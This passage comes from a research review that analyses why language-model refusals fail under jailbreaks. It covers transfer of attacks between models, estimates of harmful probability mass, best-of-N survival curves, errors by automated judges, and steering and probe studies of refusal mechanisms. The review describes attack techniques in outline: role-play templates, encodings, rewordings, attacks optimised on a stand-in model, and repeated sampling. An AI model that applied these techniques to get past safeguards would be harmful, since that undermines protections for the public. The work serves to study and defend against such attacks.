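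A listener at the talk raised a more basic objection. Refusal training may leave a model's representation of harmless prompts almost unchanged while greatly changing what it refuses, so two models could look nearly identical on this measure and differ completely in vulnerability. The listener suggested comparing representations of borderline requests instead. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found on them is stronger evidence.

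### Making two models more alike

To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues changed how similar two models were. They gave a "teacher" model 52,000 harmless instructions and no harmful requests, then trained a "student" model from another family to imitate its replies. They also trained the student on 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its safety training.

In one of three such experiments, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which is roughly equivalent to going from 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of every 100. In the other two, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher, including both the existing collection of attacks and new ones that the researchers optimised against the student.

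Angell and colleagues argue that gaps in safety training cannot fully explain jailbreaks, because the student came to share the teacher's weaknesses without being trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent their input. They recommend external classifiers because an attacker can build a better stand-in for a model by training it on the model's harmless replies.

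The experiment supports a causal effect of the imitation training. It is less certain that similarity explains the effect, because the student may also have learned how its teacher follows instructions, which matters to any jailbreak that relies on competing objectives. The researchers also chose the set of "strong" jailbreaks according to the student's responses, so the set could change during training. In 2025 they wrote that induced similarity "causally improves" transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, states in its abstract that raising similarity "systematically increases" transfer, which is closer to what they tested.

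*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) agrees with Angell and colleagues that alignment between models' representations matters, but adds that two networks can give the same output for every input and still represent the inputs differently. An attack on the input then transfers between them, but an attack on the activations may not. The researchers built attacks that directly altered language models' internal representations. These jailbroke the models under attack but did not transfer to others. In models that handle both pictures and text, attacks of this kind did transfer when the models' internal geometries were sufficiently aligned.

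The conference abstract also reports that jailbreaks giving the model a persona transfer far more often than those encoding the request, which seems to support shared representations. Its explanation is that natural language draws on what models have in common, whereas ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. But a cipher may also fail to transfer because the target can't read it, which is likely when some of the models tested have only half a billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found the reverse pattern in two capable models. Their role-play attack succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and 0% with Claude, while their encoding attack succeeded on 34% and 38%. The attacks each developer has trained against evidently matter too.

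### Predicting vulnerability from behaviour

Commercial developers rarely let outsiders inspect activations. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compare models by their completions instead. They ran 2,622 prompts on 82 models from 24 providers and converted each completion into a list of numbers that represents its content. Two models are close if their completions to the same prompts are close on average. Helm and colleagues then estimated a new model's attack success rate from its neighbours' rates, using the 79 models with complete data.

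The main result is a score of 0.94 for identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models from 50 prompts, where random guessing would score about 0.25. The method combines a model's own failure rate on those prompts, weighted at 84%, with its neighbours' failure rates. Similarity is more useful when a tester has very little data. With five prompts, similarity alone scored 0.67, while the model's own failure rate scored 0.59.

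Harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, as Angell and colleagues' results with harmless prompts would suggest. But a model's vulnerability can vary greatly even when its weights stay the same. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation), and its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

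These results also depend on the judge. A keyword judge, which looks only for stock refusal phrases, gave an average attack success rate of 0.513. A language-model judge gave 0.226 on the same 38,947 replies, so it counted as failures at least 56% of the replies that the keyword judge counted as successes. The two judges still ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, so the findings about which models are vulnerable are fairly secure. But the prediction claim depends on judges agreeing about individual requests, which a high correlation across models doesn't establish.

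Helm and colleagues also tested whether a defence carries over from one model to another. The defence placed one example of a refused attack before each prompt, and they chose the example that worked best on a given model. Using the example chosen for the most similar model lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for the example chosen for a model from the same provider. Under the language-model judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points.

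Much of that protection was over-refusal. On the models for which the researchers had chosen the examples, compliance with harmless prompts fell from 68% to 47% under the language-model judge. On attack prompts that had not been used to choose the examples, harmful compliance fell about as much as compliance with harmless prompts. A defence can thus appear to generalise because it makes the model refuse more prompts of every kind.

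### What each view predicts

The table compares the two explanations with the argument about borderline outputs. Wei et al. and Angell et al. don't discuss the margin of plain requests, so the entries about margins extend their reasoning. A crossing point here means a place in a model's activations where different attacks turn refusal into compliance.

| View | Does the margin on plain requests predict failure? | Do different attacks share a crossing point? | Do repairs generalise to new attacks? |
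|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline outputs give way first | Yes, if attacks shift requests by similar amounts | Probably, since a common crossing point would explain similar shifts | Yes, if training lowers a general willingness that new attacks also depend on |
| Safety training leaves gaps | Only weakly, because a new wording can escape the training that produced the margin | Not necessarily, because each gap may be separate | Only to inputs that resemble the training examples |
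| Models share representations | Not by itself; the attack's strength on a similar model is a better guide | Perhaps for attacks in natural language, less so for ciphers | Not reliably, unless training changes the shared representation |

The answers in the middle column are the least certain, because Angell and colleagues studied one attack on several models, while the question is about several attacks on one model. Studies that compare activations across attack types address that question more directly.

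The two explanations are partly compatible. Margins could correctly predict the order in which requests give way within one type of attack, even if gaps in training determine how far each type shifts them. A developer might then be able to predict which requests a model will answer first under a known encoding, but not what an unfamiliar encoding will do. Gaps and shared representations may also be two descriptions of the same weakness. If a model represents an English request and its Welsh translation very differently, refusal training on the English version may not carry over to the Welsh one. Broomfield and colleagues suggest bringing such representations closer together, which would also close the gap in coverage.

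The idea of a margin also fits the shared-representation view. A jailbreak's strength is roughly how far past the boundary it moves the source model, so a small difference in the target model can make a barely successful attack fail. Where the request starts relative to the boundary also seems to matter. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports that transfer correlates strongly with how much the unmodified prompt activates a model's internal refusal signal, and only weakly with how similar the prompts are in meaning.

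## Whether closeness to the boundary predicts which refusals fail

A researcher could test this prediction directly by measuring how narrowly a model refuses each request, then applying an attack not used in the measurement and checking whether the narrow refusals fail more often. Research linking a model's internal refusal signal to the transfer of attacks comes close to this test, but the signal is only a proxy for the probability that the model complies. Several experiments from 2026 estimate that probability more directly, though each leaves out part of the test.

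### Adding up the harmful continuations

Narrow refusals are hard to measure because testers often use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token (the word fragment it produces at each step). The model then gives the same reply every time, which hides how narrow the refusal was.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, count the alternatives that greedy decoding ignores. They define the harmful mass of a prompt x as

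H(x) = Σ p(y | x),

where the sum covers every continuation y of a fixed length that a judge labels harmful. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Nobody can compute this sum in full, because even a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens allows 10³² continuations of eight tokens. Kapoor and colleagues instead build a small tree of likely continuations. At each step they keep the most likely tokens, stopping when these cover 99% of the probability or when they have two tokens. After eight steps the tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 continuations. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, labels each one as harmful or safe, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

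Suppose, for example, that the model starts a refusal with probability 0.80 and a compliant answer with probability 0.15, and spreads the other 0.05 over tokens that the tree drops. After a compliant start, it produces harmful content with probability 0.60. The harmful mass is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. Greedy decoding would follow the 0.80 branch and show a refusal, but random sampling would produce harmful content about one time in 11.

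Because the tree drops branches, the result is a lower bound, and it can be loose. If the two most likely tokens covered 99% of the probability at each of the eight steps, the tree would keep 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the total. If they covered only 90%, the tree would keep about 43%, and nobody would know how much of the remaining 57% was harmful.

Eight tokens are also only about six words, so the judge can assess whether the model has begun to comply but not whether its full answer would be harmful. Kapoor and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. This is a reason to look closely at openings, but also to worry about replies that open safely and turn harmful later, which the tree would miss.

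### Four models that all refused

Kapoor and colleagues tried this on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with four open models. Under greedy decoding, no model gave a harmful answer to any of them. But their harmful masses (presumably averages over the requests) ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.004 for each of two Qwen models to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. If a request had a mass of exactly 0.211, ten random attempts would have a 91% chance of producing at least one harmful opening, compared with 2% for a mass of 0.002.

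The researchers then inserted each request into 18 jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts with a slot for the request, and took the highest mass any template produced. The last column of the table gives the change in log-odds, the scale on which a uniform attack would shift every case equally.

| Model | Harmful mass, plain request | Highest mass under 18 templates | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
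| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 4.4 |

Without the templates, Mistral had about 50 times the harmful mass of the Qwen models, but with them it had less than either. Llama was the safest in both cases. Its harmful mass was 0.002 against Qwen's 0.004 without the templates, and 0.144 against about 0.91 with them. A developer comparing the two without the templates would have thought them nearly equal.

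The shifts are rough because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds, and because taking the best of 18 templates favours the attacker. Still, rounding and averaging are unlikely to explain a gap between 2.6 and 7.8, so the constant-shift assumption looks wrong when each case is a whole model.

The table is good evidence against ranking models by their plain-prompt margins, but weak evidence about which of Llama's refusals will fail first. Mistral, Qwen and Llama had different safety training, which could change both their starting points and their responses to templates, whereas two requests to Llama share the same training. The prediction claim depends on comparing requests to the same model.

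The ordinary attack success rate would have been little help with either question, because on Mistral and both Qwen models at least one template eventually produced a harmful completion for every sampled request. On Llama, this happened for 76.7% of sampled requests.

### A correlation measured under the attack

The result most likely to be mistaken for confirmation of the prediction claim comes from a smaller experiment. Kapoor and colleagues put 30 of the requests into each of the 18 templates, producing 540 attack prompts per model. They calculated the harmful mass of each prompt, then sampled 100 full completions per prompt and had a different judge label them.

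Prompts with more harmful mass tended to produce more harmful completions. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.72 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.61 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama.

But both measurements begin with the jailbreak already in the prompt. The tree and the samples estimate nearly the same probability, so they should agree. The likely causes of the gaps between them are that the tree stops after eight tokens and drops branches, that the two judges may use different thresholds, and that 100 samples are too few to measure small risks.

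The correlation shows that the tree can be used to estimate how close a given prompt is to the model's boundary, which is useful to testers. When Kapoor and colleagues picked the template with the highest mass for each request, the attack succeeded between 2.6 and 7.4 times as often as with a template picked at random. But to predict which refusals will fail, the estimate has to work before anyone has seen the attack. Testing this would mean comparing the mass of each plain request with its success rate under each template. Kapoor and colleagues measured both quantities but don't report this comparison in their main results or appendices.

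The paper reports a regression that allowed for differences between requests and between templates. Some requests were more susceptible than others, and some templates were more successful. This is a hint of the persistent differences between requests that the prediction claim requires. How much a developer could predict depends on how large those differences are compared with effects specific to one request in one template, which the paper doesn't report.

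Llama might be a poor test case even if the missing comparison were available. An average mass of 0.002 over 100 requests could come from one request at 0.2 and 99 at zero. Those 99 would then tie for last, leaving almost no ranking to compare with the attack results.

Kapoor and colleagues also used harmful mass to guide an automated search, which repeatedly rewrites a request and keeps the most promising versions. On a small DeepSeek model, 73.3% of these searches found at least one full jailbreak, compared with 64.2% when a judge's score guided the search. But when they also used harmful mass to choose the final prompt from each search, only 31.7% of the chosen prompts were full jailbreaks. The pattern was similar on the other three models. Harmful mass was more useful for guiding the search than for choosing the final prompt, perhaps because a compliant-sounding opening often leads to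 a vague or harmless answer.

### Small changes of wording

A simpler way to find fragile refusals is to reword each request many times and count the failures. Heverin (2026) did this in *Prompt Injection Evaluations* with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models. He collected 65 requests that GPT-4o refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 refused, mostly for material related to malicious software. He wrote 25 variations of each, for example by assigning the model a role or making the request hypothetical, and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

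GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But GPT-4o failed to refuse at least one of the 25 variations for 18 of 65 original requests (27.7%), as did GPT-4.1 for 21 of 66 (31.8%).

Heverin stresses that more requests are fragile than the average suggests, but the same data also show that most are not. If every request to GPT-4o had carried the same 4.4% risk per variation, about 67% of them would have failed at least once in 25 variations, but only 27.7% did. All 71 failures came from 18 requests, which failed about 16% of the time on average, while the other 47 never failed. The pattern is the same for GPT-4.1, where the expected share was 74% and the actual share was 31.8%.

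Some refusals consistently fail more often than others when requests are reworded, and the type of output requested seemed to matter more than the style of the rewording. Requests for ransom notes succeeded in 16% of variations on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1. Requests for keylogger code succeeded in 7% and 9%, and requests for malware code never succeeded on either model. The style of rewording had a small effect, measuring 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 would mean that style determined the outcome.

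One would expect this pattern if each request had its own margin and the rewordings mostly shifted all the requests by a similar amount. But it does not test that explanation, because Heverin knew only that the model had refused each original request when he checked it, not how narrowly. The rates for each type of output may also rest on very few requests. Variations of just three requests would make 75 runs, and 12 and 18 failures in 75 runs would give exactly 16% and 24%.

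Another doubt is that two of the five styles of variation asked for something milder than the original, such as a high-level description instead of usable detail. A model that refuses to write malware but explains in general terms what malware does may be following its policy correctly. Heverin counted meaningful explanations as partial compliance, and so as failures. Some of his fragile refusals could therefore be cases where the rewording turned a prohibited request into a permitted one. Most failures were full compliance, though (3.4% of variations on GPT-4o, compared with 1.0% for partial compliance).

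The pattern across categories of harm is less neat in a broader test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers 11 kinds of hazard with 24 requests each, and its attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Indiscriminate weapons is among the categories in which models rarely gave unsafe replies to plain requests. The large rise doesn't by itself contradict the claim that closeness to the boundary predicts which refusals fail, because the category may still end with a lower rate than the others. But it does mean a low failure rate on plain requests was a poor reason to leave weapons out of jailbreak testing.

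The clearest link between a measured margin and later failure comes from a safety classifier. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) defines the margin as the distance of the classifier's score from 0.5. On one small classifier, the share of correct blocking decisions that an attack reversed fell from 55% to 0% as the margin before the attack grew. This supports the claim that closeness to a classifier's boundary predicts failure, but leaves open whether the same is true of a model's own safety boundary.

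### What repeated attempts show about the spread of risk

An attacker who keeps trying random variations of each refused request will break some requests quickly and others slowly. How fast the number of unbroken requests falls depends on how much the requests differ in their chance of breaking on each attempt. Testers can therefore learn about that variation without knowing in advance how close any single request is to the boundary.

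If a request fails with probability p per attempt, its chance of surviving N independent attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. If three requests have risks of 10%, 1% and 0.01% per attempt, an average of 45% of them survive 100 attempts, nearly all because of the second and third. If all three had the average risk of 3.7%, only 2.4% would survive. A slow decline is therefore a sign that a few weak requests cause most of the early failures.

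In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported such a slow decline for this kind of repeated attack, which they called best-of-N jailbreaking. *Escaping Alignment* recounts their finding that success seemed to follow a power law in the number of attempts. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, so testers could measure the first hundred attempts and extend the line to predict the next ten thousand.

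*Escaping Alignment* argues that the line bends. It uses a model borrowed from the physics of glass, in which a system stays trapped until a random jolt carries it over a barrier. The probability that variation a of request b produces a harmful completion is

p = e^(−α − η/T),

with a ceiling of 1. The barrier α belongs to the request and stays the same for all its variations. The barrier η is random and takes a new value with each variation. T is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. A higher temperature makes the random barrier easier to cross and leaves α unchanged.

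A request's overall risk is the average of p over all its variations, and the effective barrier E is the negative logarithm of that risk. An E of 4.6 means a 1% risk per attempt. For small risks, E almost exactly equals the margin in log-odds, but E describes the request under attack, unlike the margin the prediction claim needs.

The paper estimated these barriers by attacking 400 harmful requests on two Qwen models, with smaller tests on other models. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, E averaged 4.40 with a standard deviation of 1.76. Refusals one standard deviation below the average then fail about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for those one standard deviation above, a 34-fold difference. On the three-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was only 0.55 and the same comparison gives a threefold difference, so ranking requests by margin would be much more useful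 on the larger model.

Fine-tuning appears to create much of this inequality. Before fine-tuning, the seven-billion-parameter model had an average barrier of 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.32. A barrier of 0.72 corresponds to a harmful completion about half the time. Fine-tuning made harmful completions harder to elicit for nearly every request, but far more so for some requests than others.

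The random barriers also vary widely. For a typical request on the fine-tuned model, the median variation has about a 0.04% chance of success, while the average over all variations is about 1.3%, so a small share of variations causes most of the failed refusals. Random variations of one request differ this much even when they are all made in the same way, which is another reason to doubt that an attack shifts every prompt equally.

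### Forecasting how many requests fail, and which

If the barriers follow a bell curve, as *Escaping Alignment* found, the power law can't hold exactly. A power law would keep the slope of the line constant, but a bell curve makes it steepen as the requests with low barriers run out. On the larger Qwen model, the slope rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000.

Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually turns into an exponential. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the size of the test set. Once attackers have broken all but the hardest request, the survival curve is that request's own exponential. In smaller samples drawn from the same 400 requests, the change came earlier, as this explanation predicts.

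The corrected law gives better forecasts. When fitted to the first 100 variations, it predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variations with a typical error of a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models. An earlier method by Feng and colleagues, which assumes a different spread of risks, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. The law also predicted the survival of new requests. When it was fitted to a random half of the 400 requests, its typical error on the other half was at most a factor of 1.2, as long as the labels came from the stricter of the paper's judging methods.

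These forecasts predict how many requests will fail, so even a perfect one would not tell a developer which request will fail next. A comparison the paper made almost in passing is more useful for that. It measured each request's effective barrier twice, once with 100 variations and 300 completions per variation, and again with 10,000 variations and one completion per variation. The two sets of barriers correlated at 0.85 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.96 on the larger.

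That supports a limited version of the prediction claim. A request whose refusal is weak under one batch of random variations is very likely to be weak under the next. A developer who ran the first of these tests, which takes 30,000 completions per request, could then predict fairly accurately which refusals a patient attacker would break first with the same method.

The method has to be the same, though. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal encoding of the prompt, and a smaller set altered characters in the text. The general form of the law held in both cases, but the fitted barriers differed. The paper compares the two distributions but doesn't report whether the same requests were weak in both. It also did not test rewordings that change a prompt's meaning, and it excludes attacks that learn from earlier attempts, which are the kinds of change a new jailbreak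 is likely to bring.

The law also implies that no fixed margin separates endangered refusals from safe ones, because which refusals are borderline depends on the number of attempts. After N attempts, the refusals about to fail are those with a risk of roughly 1/N per attempt. For a user who tries ten times, these are the refusals that fail one time in ten. An attacker who tries 10,000 times will have broken those much earlier, and the borderline refusals are then the ones that fail one time in 10,000. Against an attacker who makes few attempts, a developer gains most by strengthening the weakest refusals, but the paper finds that a few extremely high barriers matter more against an attacker who makes many.

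### When the judge is wrong near the boundary

All these margins depend on which completions are judged harmful, and that judgment can affect the margin more than the model does. *Escaping Alignment* had two automated judges label the same 12 million completions from the smaller Qwen model. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. The average barrier was 3.07 using Granite's labels and 6.53 using HarmBench's. For a typical request, these barriers correspond to one failure in about 22 attempts and one in about 685, respectively.

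The paper's human auditor confirmed only 14% of Granite's flags, compared with 79% of HarmBench's, which suggests that Granite put the requests much too close to the boundary. The errors were also unevenly spread. For the 20 requests hardest to jailbreak, the auditor confirmed just two of 97 completions that Granite alone had flagged. False alarms made up about 1.4% of all completions for those requests.

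A false-alarm rate of this size hides most of the differences between well-protected requests. If the judge wrongly flags a share ε of the safe completions and catches all the harmful ones, the measured risk is

ε + (1 − ε)p.

If ε is 1.4%, two requests with true risks of 1% and 0.01% have measured risks of about 2.4% and 1.4%. The hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold, and the safer request appears to fail about 140 times as often as it does. This may partly explain why the barriers on the smaller Qwen model looked so similar under Granite, where their standard deviation was 0.55, compared with 1.16 under HarmBench.

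Missed harm distorts the ranking less, provided the judge misses the same share for every request. If the judge catches 30% of harmful completions for each request, every risk appears to be about 30% of its true size, and the order stays the same. A constant false alarm rate also preserves the order in principle, but it shrinks the differences between requests until sampling noise can reverse them. If the false alarm rate varies by topic, the judge can produce a false ranking.

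The same paper contains a possible example of this. On a second set of 200 requests, Granite's labels gave clearly different average barriers for six categories of harm, from 2.6 to 3.8. These differences were no longer statistically significant under HarmBench's labels, or when both judges had to agree. Stricter labels leave fewer failures to analyse, so a real difference could have become undetectable. But a developer who relied on Granite might have spent the safety budget on the topics with the most false alarms.

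Such errors can also make closeness to the boundary seem to predict failures when it doesn't. Suppose a judge tends to flag any reply that mentions explosives. Refusals of requests about explosives will appear to fail more often, both with and without an attack. The measured margin then predicts the measured failures, even if the model refused every time. This could have inflated the correlations of 0.85 and 0.96 between repeated measurements, because they used Granite's labels. Kapoor and colleagues reduced the problem by using one judge for the tree and another for the sampled completions, though two judges can share a bias. They report no human audit, and a few mislabelled openings could account for harmful masses as small as 0.002 and 0.004.

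Under a very lenient definition of failure, every request can count as a failure, which leaves nothing to rank. In the repeated-sampling test by Nguyen and colleagues, keyword matching found at least one failure for every request, while their stricter judge found one for only half of them.

Harm that both judges miss may be the larger problem. The audit in *Escaping Alignment* also covered 96 completions that neither judge had flagged, and three turned out to be harmful. Both judges passed about 3.8 million of the four million completions in that run, so a 3% rate would mean that both missed nearly 120,000 harmful completions, compared with roughly 29,000 that at least one caught. This estimate rests on only three cases, and the audit counted even partial or degraded help as harmful. But even at 1%, the lower end of the paper's 95% confidence interval, both judges would have missed about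 38,000.

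## Whether different jailbreaks cross the boundary in the same place

Counting harmful completions can show that two jailbreaks succeed on the same requests, but researchers examine the model's activations to learn whether they succeed in the same way. If every jailbreak turned refusal into compliance through the same internal change, a ranking of requests by how much of that change they need might hold for new jailbreaks. Otherwise, each kind of jailbreak may need its own ranking.

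### Looking for a boundary in activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and we can treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers usually study the point for the last token of the request, where the model has processed the whole request but hasn't started to reply. They then check whether the requests the model refuses lie in a different region from those it answers.

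In the simplest method, researchers average the activations for each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. If the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones, the difference would be (2, 1), an arrow pointing from harmless to harmful. The arrow only describes how the groups differ, so if the harmful requests also happen to be longer, some of it will represent length.

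A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that a jailbreak will succeed. Nonlinear probes can combine activations in more complicated ways. If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain the relevant information, but the model may not use that information when it refuses.

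Steering is a better test of cause. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model writes its reply. If the reply changes, the intervention caused the change. But steering can change the reply even if jailbreaks don't work through that direction. A large change to the activations may also damage the model. A good experiment therefore compares the direction with a random one of the same length and checks that the model can still do other tasks.

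The average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests is often called the refusal direction. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) describes how Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse by adding this direction to its activations, and stopped it refusing by removing the direction. One internal change can therefore be enough to jailbreak a model. But an ordinary jailbreak changes only the prompt, and different prompts could defeat refusal in different ways.

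### Using one jailbreak's direction against another

Ball and colleagues applied 24 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 13B, an open model that is easy to jailbreak. The types included role-play, fiction and rules about formatting. For each of the 12 most effective, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. They then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations as it replied.

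On average, only about 3% of the jailbreaks still worked when the subtracted vector came from a different type. This suggests that the types work in related ways, because otherwise subtracting a role-play vector should do little to a formatting jailbreak.

The published version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) extended the experiment to seven models and 26 types of jailbreak. The table gives the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after steering. For the last column, the researchers removed a "harmfulness" component, explained below, from the jailbreak vectors.

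| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 56.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 61.3% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 71.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 80.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 85.3% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 57.2% | 35.4% |

(The paper prints the same average and standard deviation for the last two models in the final column, which may be a copying error.)

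These are large effects, and adding the vectors to the activations also broke the models' refusals much more often than adding a random vector did. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models, which resisted most jailbreaks, so each had only 37 to 50 successful examples to test. Steering also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a test of general knowledge by 16 percentage points, so its near-perfect result may partly reflect damage to the model. The Vicuna and MPT models lost at most 2.8 points, which is too little to explain their results.

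In 2024, Ball and colleagues also computed a control vector from requests translated into Italian. Translation succeeded as a jailbreak only 3.7% of the time, so they treated this vector as another source of noise. But subtracting it left only 38% of the other jailbreaks working, on average, compared with 79% for a random vector. Subtracting the vectors from effective jailbreaks reduced success much further, so those vectors contain something that the Italian one lacks. Still, part of the effect seems to come from something that rewordings share whether or not they jailbreak the model.

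Steering may therefore work partly by moving an unusual prompt's activations back towards those of plain requests, which safety training covered. That would fit the view that jailbreaks exploit gaps in training, and would resemble the rewriting defence that Broomfield and colleagues tested.

### How much of the effect comes from harmfulness

Ball and colleagues suspected that successful jailbreaks weaken a signal that marks the request as harmful. To find this signal, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, then took the average difference in activations between the two versions. Adding this average difference to a model's activations made the models refuse harmless questions. In most of the models, jailbreaks weakened the signal at the end of the request.

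The researchers then removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering. On Vicuna 13B, 48% of the jailbreaks still worked, compared with 2% before. The vectors also became much less effective on the other models except MPT, where little changed. A weaker harmfulness signal therefore seems to be an important shared mechanism on six of the seven models, though not the only one.

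It is less clear that jailbreaks succeed by pushing this signal below a common threshold. If they did, the types that weakened it most should succeed most often. Requests for poems were among those that weakened it most, but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for the best role-play jailbreak. Poems may also contain less usable information, which would make the judge less likely to count them as harmful. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, for example when a jailbreak exploits competing objectives.

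A high cosine similarity between two jailbreak vectors is weak evidence that the jailbreaks work in the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The jailbreak vectors had an average similarity of 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. Removing the harmfulness component reduced this only slightly, even though it removed much of the vectors' power to restore refusals. The vectors must therefore share something else that accounts for most of their similarity but has less effect on refusal.

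### Predicting whether an unfamiliar attack will succeed

The main evidence against a shared mechanism comes from probes. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, making 10,800 attempts (presumably including the 300 unmodified requests). They ran these on five open models and used HarmBench's automated judge to label the completions. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the labels from the activations at the end of the prompt.

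In the first test, the probes had seen examples of every method during training. Half of the attempts in the data had succeeded, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In a later test, the researchers took the ten most successful methods and held out one at a time. The table gives the range of average accuracies across three probe designs.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar methods | Average accuracy on held-out methods |
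|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | at least 70% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | over 80% | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | at least 70% | 41–51% |

An earlier version of *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Field and Casper, 2024), which tested only Gemma 7B, found a starker contrast. A linear probe was right 93% of the time on jailbreak methods seen in training and 64% of the time on held-out ones. A nonlinear probe was right 87% and 59% of the time, respectively.

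Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features that do not overlap. The probes' accuracies don't fully support this, because a probe can do well on familiar methods by recognising which method the attacker used. Methods should be easy to recognise, since both research teams found that activations cluster by type of jailbreak. On Gemma in 2024, the most successful method worked 83% of the time and the median method 4%. Suppose a researcher tried two methods with those success rates on 300 requests each. A probe that predicted success for every attempt with the first and failure for every attempt with the second would be right 89.5% of the time, without containing any information about why a particular attempt works. That probe would be no help in predicting which attempts with a third method succeed.

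A probe can also fail on a new method because its threshold is wrong. If the new method shifts all its outputs in the same direction, a probe could rank the attempts perfectly and still score badly. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of transfer between models by using a measure that depended only on ranking. The held-out sets in the 2025 version seem to contain every request, whether or not the attack succeeded, so the two outcomes were not balanced. If a method succeeds on 14% of requests, a probe that always predicts failure scores 86% and one that always predicts success scores 14%. The held-out sets from 2024 were balanced, though, and some probes scored below 50% on them, which a misplaced threshold can't explain by itself.

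The same researchers' steering experiment fits less well with the idea of entirely separate mechanisms. They used probes trained on a mixture of attacks to alter the activations for 100 plain harmful requests. Averaged over the five models, steering with a nonlinear probe reduced compliance from 21.0% to 4.8%, while a linear probe reduced it to 15.2%. Steering the opposite way with the nonlinear probe raised compliance to 41.0%. Steering with these probes therefore affected refusal even when the prompt contained no attack. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

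### How both findings could be true

Ball and colleagues tested whether a change derived from one type of jailbreak could undo another, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether the signs that separate success from failure under some attacks also do so under a new one. A small example shows how the change can work against another jailbreak even when the signs don't carry over to it.

Suppose three numbers describe a model's activations, and the model refuses whenever the first number is above zero. A plain harmful request produces activations of (1, 0, 0). At full strength, attack A shifts them by (−3, 3, 0) and attack B shifts them by (−3, 0, 3). Weaker versions of each attack shift them only part of the way. Both attacks reach the boundary at one third of full strength, but A crosses at (0, 1, 0) and B at (0, 0, 1).

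Steering with one attack's direction also works against the other attack. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. At full strength, B moves the request to (−2, 0, 3), and subtracting A's direction from that point gives (1, −3, 3). The first coordinate is above zero again, so the model refuses.

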